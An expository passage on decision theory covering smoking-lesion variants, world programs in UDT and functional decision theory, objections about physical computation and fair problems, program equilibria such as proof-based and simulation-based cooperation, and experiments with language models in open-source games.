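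Neal constructs a version without an urge to notice. Everyone has the same beliefs and the same desire to smoke, but the lesion affects which decision rule people use. EDT now seems to recommend not smoking. In the simplest form of this version, the lesion fixes the rule completely:

```
def by_rule(lesion):
    chooser = rule_a if lesion else rule_b
    health = -100 if lesion else 0
    return health + (1 if chooser() == "smoke" else 0)
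```

If `rule_a` returns "smoke" and `rule_b` doesn't, every smoker has the lesion and nobody else does. But the line that sets `health` calls neither rule. An agent that runs `rule_a` has the lesion whatever the rule returns, so it should smoke. An agent that runs `rule_b` would also gain by smoking. UDT therefore gives the same answer as Neal, despite the perfect correlation.

The answer changes if the condition in the `health` line of `susan` becomes `agent() == "smoke"`. Smoking then leaves the agent 99 worse off overall. This program might describe a malicious doctor who ran each patient's decision procedure and gave the lesion to those who would smoke. The doctor's patients would produce the same statistics as `by_rule`. Ordinary biology gives no reason to write the program that way, which is why most people find the case easy.

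MacAskill argues that functional decision theory gives this difference too much weight. He imagines a physical trait that inclines people to take one box and also causes money to appear in the opaque box. The theory recommends taking both boxes. If a person instead looks at the trait and puts the money in, MacAskill expects the theory to recommend one box, because somebody is now making a prediction. But the program is `payout(1 if trait else 2)` in both cases, and the condition doesn't call the agent. A commenter on the critique made the same point using causal diagrams, in which the trait still comes before the decision.

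He also imagines making the trait gradually more complicated until it amounts to a full predictor. At some point a tiny physical change would have to reverse the recommendation. Demski and others replied that this happens in any theory that picks the option with the highest value. Someone choosing between two hotels will switch when a small price change makes the other one cheaper. Near the switch, the two hotels are almost equally good, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference. The same is true of a predictor that depends on the agent to a measurable degree, like the one that copies a random person from the sample. Demski and others don't explain in their reply how to measure the degree for a process that is halfway to being a predictor.

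### Twins who reason alike but not identically

Neal considers the prisoner's dilemma closer to the impersonal problem than to the standard one. In Neal's version, two embezzlers named Alice and Sue have each authorized a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. Before the money goes out, each can secretly replace this with a payment of $1,000 to herself. They care only about their own money and will never meet again. Here is a program for Alice:

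```
def embezzlers(same, habit):
    sue = agent() if same else habit
    return (1000000 if sue == "C" else 0) + (1000 if agent() == "D" else 0)
```

If Sue runs Alice's procedure with probability *s*, cooperating gains Alice 1,000,000*s* − 1,000 on average, so Alice should cooperate when *s* is more than one in a thousand.

EDT can reach the same figure without any shared procedure. In Neal's calculation, Alice doesn't know what fraction of embezzlers cooperate, and she treats her own choice as one more observation. Suppose her opinion is worth 200 earlier observations, split evenly between the two choices. Her probability that Sue cooperates is then about half a percentage point higher if Alice cooperates than if she defects, which makes cooperating worth $3,975 more. EDT would stop recommending cooperation only if her opinion were worth 1,000 or more such observations.

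Half a percentage point could also be the chance that Sue runs Alice's procedure, in which case cooperating is worth $3,975 more under UDT too. But if the two women only come from the same population, `same` is always false and Alice should defect. Unlike EDT, UDT requires distinguishing these cases.

Neal favours the population reading and recommends defecting. One reason is that Sue would be just as good a forecast of any other embezzler of the same type, such as Mary, so nobody is predicting Alice in particular. This is weak evidence against a shared procedure, because an exact copy of Alice would also be a good forecast of every other copy.

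In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, an agent with an exact twin imagines both outputs changing together. If the twins are inexact, whoever writes the program has to decide how much of each person counts as the algorithm. For example, Alice and Sue might compare payoffs in the same way but choose different lunches. The program can leave out the difference over lunch if only the comparison of payoffs affects their choice in the decision problem, but it has to include Sue's mood if that also influences her.

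A case from Schwarz shows how much can depend on this. A man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make him miserable. His father faced exactly the same choice and used functional decision theory, as he does. Suppose the man values never existing at 0, a miserable life at 1 and a happy one at 10:

```
def family():
    if father() == "no": return 0
    return 1 if agent() == "yes" else 10
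```

If `father()` always returns the same output as `agent()`, "yes" is worth 1 and "no" is worth 0, so the man should have the child. If his father had children only because it was the custom, "no" is worth 10.

Schwarz concludes that followers of functional decision theory have much worse lives here than followers of CDT. That is true if only the son's program changes to CDT and his father still uses functional decision theory. If both had used CDT, the son would not have been born. But the son already exists, and he may reasonably want a very good argument that his father's reasoning was the same as his own before accepting a miserable life.

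### Two calculators

In all these programs, the programmer decides which lines call `agent()`. MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about which parts of the physical world run the agent's code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* distinguishes abstract computation, which mathematicians can study without considering machines, from concrete computation in computers and brains. The world programs in this literature are abstract, so anyone who uses them to make a real decision has to say which physical processes carry out which abstract computations.

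MacAskill gives the example of two calculators, an ordinary one and one from a foreign country that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the negative of each answer, so the two run different algorithms. If the foreigners use the sign for positive numbers, both run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which interpretation is right. If so, even a predictor that simulates the player runs the player's algorithm only under some interpretations of its symbols, and functional decision theory recommends taking one box or both depending on the interpretation.

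He raises a further problem for anyone who tries to supply the missing fact. Most accounts of physical computation match physical states to the steps of an algorithm, and many different matchings are usually possible. Some process in the US economy might match the agent's algorithm. An agent that imagined a different output would then have to imagine a different economy, even though the economy has nothing to do with the boxes.

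Schwarz's objections concern what happens after someone has identified the algorithm. Like Schwarz, Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, counts the lack of an account of impossible suppositions among the main challenges for functional decision theory. Schwarz asks in particular whether an agent that imagines giving a different answer to one problem may assume that its other answers stay the same. UDT's policies list the output for each input separately, so a programmer can change one output without changing the rest. In a person or a real computer, the same steps may produce many of the answers, so the description of the algorithm has to specify which answers change together.

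Schwarz suggests a simpler supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem." This is mathematically possible, since agents of that kind could exist. But the agent still has to decide whether its twin or the people in a predictor's sample are also of that kind.

### Replies to the objection

A commenter on MacAskill's critique replied that the two calculators are equivalent, and that the problem at hand determines how to read them. A predictor that simulates a player in French might output "deux boîtes" where the player says "two boxes". That output means two-boxing if it leads somebody to leave the opaque box empty, whatever notation the predictor uses.

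This reply deals with the calculators fairly well. Even if the foreign one computes a different function, anyone who knows what the ordinary one shows can work out what the foreign one shows. The two results don't have to be the same, but the agent must know how they are related, as in Dai's example of a program that returns only part of the agent's output. The reply doesn't rule out accidental matches such as the one with the economy. Demski agreed that a satisfactory account of computation must exclude these and called them one of the main obstacles to finding one.

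Demski also proposed treating the dependence between computations as subjective, the way Bayesians treat probabilities. An agent unsure whether the predictor runs its algorithm can then divide its weight between world programs in which the forecast depends on its output and programs in which it doesn't, just as an agent unsure about `agent2()` would.

Assigning a weight to the possibility that something else runs its code lets the agent reach a decision, but this is most convincing when the agent has something to be uncertain about. Alice may not know how Sue thinks, for example, and could learn more by talking to her. But if MacAskill is right, two people could know every physical fact about a predictor and still disagree about whether it runs the player's algorithm. Their weights would then reflect how they choose to describe the world. Demski finds some of this indeterminacy tolerable,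 because Bayesians already allow people to start from different probabilities, but concedes that more of it is worse.

Demski has another reason to want a fact about which computations are running. Anyone who thinks that consciousness or suffering depends on computation needs such a fact too, and the argument that a player might be the predictor's simulation also relies on one. This means that more views face the problem, but it doesn't solve it. A two-boxer who rejects that view of the mind, and doesn't think they might be a simulation, doesn't need such a fact.

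A more demanding approach is to choose the description that best predicts how things behave. Suppose that two machines have given the same yes-or-no answers to 1,000 varied questions. Listing the second machine's answers separately takes about 1,000 bits, so a world program that does this is much longer than one that runs the same function in both places. A simplicity prior gives nearly all the weight to the shorter program. An accidental match with the economy doesn't shorten the program in this way, because it requires a table that turns prices into the agent's outputs, and that table would be about as long as the list of outputs it reproduced.

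An agent might learn such dependences from experience. Demski imagines a robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. The robot would probably find it easier to conclude that it controls the simulation than to discover that the two run on separate computers. Demski doesn't think this is a proper foundation, because the robot would reach the useful answer by accident, using methods designed to find physical causes.

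Prediction is also least helpful in the cases where Neal and his opponents disagree. `old_data` and `shared_data` can fit the same survey equally well, just as `by_rule` and the program with the malicious doctor fit the same medical records. Neal's participants choose only once, so they can't do what the robot can, which is to vary its moves over many rounds and see whether its opponent follows. To decide between `old_data` and `shared_data`, they would have to know how the people in the sample reasoned as well as what those people chose.

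MacAskill calls functional decision theory a "promissory note" until somebody explains this kind of dependence. Demski replies that causal decision theory also takes its causal structure as given. The comparison is partly fair, but people have well-tested ways to discover causes. In Neal's story about the lesion, researchers randomly assign people to smoke or not and find no difference in cancer rates. Nobody has an equally established test for what would change if a decision procedure returned a different output everywhere it runs.

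### From the physical world to a program

Dai's scheme in *Towards a New Decision Theory* treats the physical universe as a program that calls the agent's code S. But a program built from the laws of physics would track things like particles and fields, and would have no line labelled `S(X)`. An AI would have to recognize itself in the pattern of physical events, and MacAskill's objection applies to this step.

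The AI would also need to know which possible runs of the program are good. Slepnev's `world()` makes this easy by returning a number of dollars. The history of a physics program might contain only the positions of particles, and someone who wants $1,000,000 would have to specify which arrangements count as money and which person counts as them. Two programs could calculate the same physical events in a different order, and the AI should value them equally even though their histories look different. If a predictor simulates the player, the history also contains something very like a person opening a box full of money, and the AI's preferences have to specify whether that counts as getting the money.

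Dai called faithfully translating preferences about the physical universe into preferences about programs "a second major open problem", alongside reasoning under mathematical uncertainty. If the translation is wrong, an AI could find every place where the universe runs its code and still pursue an outcome its designer doesn't want. Dai recommended extending the theory to every mathematical structure, which would require turning vague human preferences into exact preferences about all of those structures.

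A commenter on Dai's post explained that programmers can't write the preferences down because people can't state their preferences in full, even though they use them all the time. An engineer can enter the laws of mechanics and a building's plan into a computer, which then works out whether the building will stand, but people have no comparable plan of their preferences to enter.

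## Worlds that read the agent's code instead of calling it

Slepnev's `world()` uses only what `agent()` returns. A world program that contains the agent's code could also treat that code as text and reward the agent according to the code's length or spelling. In 2011, commenters on one of Slepnev's posts disagreed about whether that would still be a decision problem.

### Two ways to connect an agent to a world

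One commenter wanted the world program to receive the agent's strategy as an argument, meaning an input that the world can call like any other function. Otherwise, the commenter said, stupid cases would count as decision problems, such as a world that pays a dollar if the agent's source code is a prime number. (Computers store text as strings of digits, so any program is also a number.) Here is Newcomb's problem in the commenter's form, followed by the prime number case in Slepnev's:

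```
def newcomb(strategy):
    box2 = 1000000 if strategy() == 1 else 0
    return box2 + (1000 if strategy() == 2 else 0)

def prime_dollar():
    return 1 if is_prime(number(source(agent))) else 0
```

In the first program, the world can call `strategy` but can't read its code, so two strategies that return the same output for every input always get the same payout. This form can express Newcomb's problem, identical twins and counterfactual mugging, because in those problems the payout depends only on the agent's outputs. It can't express the prime number case, or Drescher's problem with the weaker predictor, where the payout depends on how much the agent calculates. A world that contains the agent can express all of these problems.

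Slepnev replied that the real world is of the second kind, since a human mind runs inside the universe it is trying to control. Nesov saw nothing wrong with the prime number case. The agent's code is the same whatever it returns, so every action has the same result, and a decision theory can correctly conclude that the choice doesn't matter. That is true for the agent, but its programmer could keep changing a comment in the code until the number came out prime.

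The commenter thought the two forms were equivalent if translated carefully, and that passing the strategy in as an argument made gaps in a problem easier to notice. This form requires the world to refer to the agent's choices only through that argument. One reply asked how anybody could enforce this, since somebody might copy the agent's code, rename everything in it, run it inside several layers of emulators and put the result in the world. The commenter answered that whoever writes the world does so before the strategy exists, just as a question comes before its answer. But the agent's code does exist by then, even if nobody knows yet what strategy it will choose, and the world copies that code. Trying out each strategy while a hidden copy stays fixed is an example of Nesov's explicit dependence bias.

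Passing the strategy in therefore suits someone who poses a puzzle and knows where all the copies are. An agent that has to find the copies itself needs the other form. As a compromise, Slepnev suggested defining a class of "fair" world programs and trying to solve only those.

### Payoffs that depend only on outputs

Roughly, a problem is fair if the payoff depends only on the agent's outputs, but people disagree about which outputs count. A 2012 LessWrong post, *Problematic Problems for TDT*, counts only the agent's choices in the problem itself, not its method of choosing or its choices in other problems. Yudkowsky's looser version, as a commenter on the post summarised it, also counts what others predict the agent will do, so it allows predictors that make mistakes. Counterfactual mugging is fair only if the definition also counts what the agent would output for inputs it may never receive.

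A world that punishes one theory by name fails all these versions. In the post's example, the opaque box is empty if Omega detects that the player follows timeless decision theory (TDT), and holds $1 million otherwise:

```
def discrimination():
    box2 = 0 if follows_tdt(source(agent)) else 1000000
    return box2 + (1000 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

Every agent should take both boxes here. A TDT agent gets $1,000 and all others get $1,001,000, but this is no evidence against TDT, because anyone can write a similar world for any theory. One commenter imagined Alphabetic Decision Theory, which picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Agents that follow it do very well in a world that pays them and tortures everyone else.

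A CDT agent misses the million in Newcomb's problem because of what it returns, and any program that returned 1 in its place would get the money. Two-boxers may feel that the problem discriminates against CDT as `discrimination()` does against TDT, but in `discrimination()` a TDT agent can't fill the box by returning something else. Some outputs can still be better than others in an unfair world. If Newcomb's problem also gave every CDT agent $1 billion regardless of what it returned, a TDT agent should still take one box and leave with $1 million instead of $1,000, although every CDT agent would be richer.

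### A predictor that runs somebody else's program

The 2012 post was mainly about two problems that seem fair but on which TDT does worse than its rivals. In the first, Omega announces that it has already simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. Omega put $1 million in the opaque box if the simulated agent took one box, and nothing if it took both.

```
def problem1():
    box2 = 1000000 if tdt() == 1 else 0
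    return box2 + (1000 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

A TDT agent can prove that `tdt()` returns the same value as the agent does, so it takes one box and gets $1 million. Any other agent can work out that `tdt()` returns 1, take both boxes and get $1,001,000. If the transparent box held almost $1 million, the other agents would get almost twice as much as the TDT agent.

`problem1()` doesn't check who the player is, but for a TDT agent alone, `tdt()` is a hidden copy of the player. If TDT recommended both boxes, `tdt()` would return 2 and the TDT agent would get $1,000. This dependence is easy to miss when the strategy is passed in as an argument, because `tdt()` then looks like a constant and TDT seems simply to have chosen the wrong output.

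A stricter definition of fairness would require each output to lead to the same payoff for every agent:

| World | Agent | Payoff for output 1 | Payoff for output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | any | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| `discrimination()` | TDT | $0 | $1,000 |
| `discrimination()` | any other | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| `problem1()` | TDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| `problem1()` | any other | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

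Only Newcomb's problem passes. This agrees with a commenter who argued that TDT agents don't face the same problem as other agents, because the others know they aren't the simulation. However, the table assumes that changing a TDT agent's output also changes what `tdt()` returns. A two-boxer who holds the contents of the box fixed would fill in the last column differently, even for Newcomb's problem. So the stricter definition isn't neutral between the theories people want to use it to compare. It is also hard to apply, since no general method can determine whether part of a world computes the same thing as TDT.

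A TDT agent might escape the problem by differing slightly from the simulated agent. Suppose two programs, Alice and Bob, differ only in a comment that gives their names, and Omega reveals that it simulated Alice. Bob can see that he isn't the simulated program, so he takes both boxes. In a prisoner's dilemma between them, each sees a copy of itself with a different comment, so the situation is symmetric and they can still cooperate. Another participant feared that variants that can tell themselves apart this way would cooperate only with exact clones. Omega can also simulate Bob instead, in which case Bob does worse than Alice.

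In a further variant that doesn't single out TDT, Omega tosses a fair coin and simulates a CDT agent on heads and a TDT agent on tails. The simulated CDT agent takes both boxes and the simulated TDT agent takes one, so the opaque box is full only on tails. A real TDT player then averages $500,000 and a real CDT player $501,000. If TDT agents also took both boxes, every player would get $1,000, and if CDT agents also took one box, every player would get $1 million. CDT players come out ahead only because CDT's two-boxing costs them $1,000 less than it costs TDT players.

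The post's second problem has ten boxes, and the player may take only one. Omega works out which box a TDT agent is least likely to take, choosing the lowest number if there is a tie, and puts $1 million there. A TDT agent can do no better than pick at random, which gives it a 10% chance of getting the money. Random picking makes all ten boxes tie, so the money goes in box 1, and any other agent can work this out and take it. Adding more boxes makes the TDT agent's chance arbitrarily small, and Omega could do the same to any other theory by simulating its followers instead. No theory can therefore beat all its rivals in every problem of this kind, but the goal can still be a theory that gets its own followers the best result available to them.

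In a 2026 interview on episode 49 of the podcast AXRP, the researcher Caspar Oesterheld said that most people probably agree that payoffs in a fair problem should depend on behaviour, but that he doesn't think this condition is enough.

### Players who read each other's programs

In a *program game*, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses a move. From one player's point of view, the other program is part of the world, and it may react to the text of their program as well as to its behaviour. Here are three programs for the prisoner's dilemma. In each, `other` is the text of the opponent's program:

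```
def same_text(other):
    return "C" if other == source(same_text) else "D"

def prover(other):
    if finds_proof("other cooperates with prover"): return "C"
    return "D"

def simulator(other):
    if random() < 0.01: return "C"
    return run(other, source(simulator))
```

The first is again CliqueBot, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004, though others had proposed similar programs since the 1980s. With the payoffs used earlier, two players who both submit `same_text` get 3 each. If one switches to any other program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 2. So neither player gains by switching alone. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a *program equilibrium*.

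This cooperation doesn't depend on UDT. A follower of CDT who expects to face `same_text` has a causal reason to submit it too, because the choice of program changes how the opponent's program acts. In the problem of the identical twins, by contrast, neither twin's move causes the other's.

Tennenholtz also proved a general theorem for program games. As stated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), an equilibrium can achieve any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, provided no player gets less than the others could hold them to. To ensure that every program finished, Tennenholtz allowed only programs without loops. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) allowed more general programs but reduced a player's payoff the longer their program ran.

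Since even an extra space makes two such programs defect, the players have to agree beforehand on exactly what to submit. Looser tests are easy to fool. As Oesterheld remembered it, many programs in an early tournament looked for particular words in their opponent's code, and the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

### Cooperating by proof

Slepnev proposed `prover`, which follows the same rule as FairBot, in 2010. It cooperates only if it finds a formal proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. This looks circular when two such programs meet, since each seems to be waiting for the other. Löb's theorem breaks the circle. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate:

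1. Suppose there is a proof of P. Both searches then find what they are looking for, so both programs cooperate and P is true.
2. The formal system can establish step 1 by reading the two programs.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

This is the same kind of self-fulfilling proof that makes an agent take a $5 bill instead of a $10 one, but here it helps. When the searches have a length limit, the limit must be large enough and the argument must use the bounded version of Löb's theorem. Barasz and colleagues studied a wider family of such programs under idealised conditions, and added a note in 2021 that the corresponding results for limited searches had not yet been proved.

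If its axioms are sound, `prover` never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But it does cooperate with a program that always returns C, although defecting would earn 5 instead of 3. In *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, Altair (2013) considers this a waste, and so doesn't accept `prover` as a true example of TDT. In practice, `prover` may also be unable to prove anything about some opponents, such as large neural networks.

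*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* shows that when `prover` plays against its mirror image, `prover` defects and the mirror image cooperates. The mirror image is a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Swapping C and D everywhere turns each program into the other and, in the paper's formal system, turns any proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. Since `prover` never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects.

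The outcomes for other pairs are still unknown. One program in the paper defects only against opponents whose text exactly matches the mirror-image program. It cooperates with `prover` only because its search for a match fails. To cooperate in return, `prover` would need to prove within the same length limit that this search fails, and nobody knows whether a proof that short exists.

### Cooperating by simulation

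Simulation avoids the need for proofs, but two programs that simply ran each other would never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this by having the program sometimes cooperate without looking at its opponent, as `simulator` does one time in a hundred. When two copies meet:

1. The first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on.
2. Each run has a 1% chance of returning C immediately, so the chain stops after 100 runs on average.
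3. Every earlier run copies the answer it receives, so the C passes all the way back.

Both players therefore cooperate every time. A player that always defects against `simulator` gets 5 one time in a hundred and 2 otherwise, an average of 2.03, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Oesterheld compares the program to *tit for tat*, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

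`simulator` can also cooperate with `prover`. If `prover` cooperates, `simulator` does too, whether it returns C immediately or copies `prover`'s move. `prover` then finds the proof it needs through Löb's theorem, by the same argument as before. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines whether different kinds of cooperative program can work together.

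With three players, this method may never end. A program that simulates both opponents 99% of the time starts 1.98 new runs on average, and each of those does the same. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many rounds of simulation there will be, and each simulated program receives a shortened sequence, so the simulation eventually ends. These programs can support any payoffs that leave every player strictly better off than the worst the others could force on them. Without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't support all the payoffs covered by Tennenholtz's theorem.

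Both `prover` and `simulator` are fairer opponents than `same_text` because they respond to what the opponent does rather than how its code is written. Oesterheld pointed out that researchers understand this robustness intuitively but usually don't define it formally. For example, it isn't clear how severely a program should punish an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time.

### Partial views and language models

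Few real players can read all of each other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* therefore also considers programs that receive only the probability that they are facing each possible opponent program. If players can change what their programs do without changing what the opponent sees, the possible equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, so everyone defects in the prisoner's dilemma.

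The paper tests eight programs at different levels of transparency, from 0 (no information about the opponent) to 1 (full knowledge of its identity). In one set of simulations, each program cooperated only if it was at least 80% sure that it was facing a program it would cooperate with. Every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but full cooperation became possible at 0.48, and every simulated population reached it when the more successful programs could spread. The exact threshold depends on the choice of programs and how the experimenters measured their similarity.

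Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can play such games. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled.

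In one experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other and rewrote them over ten stages. Each program received its opponent's code, and the model could also study the opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and mostly settled on variants of tit for tat. In a simulation of evolution based on the results, a population of agents told to cooperate was stable, and so was a population of agents told to deceive. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, agents told only to maximise their own score took over the population.

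These experiments show that models can often predict what a program will do, but they are weak evidence that reading code leads to cooperation. Each program played ten rounds against its opponent, so it could reward cooperation and punish defection without reading the opponent's code. A one-round prisoner's dilemma would be a better test, because the code would be a program's only information about its opponent.
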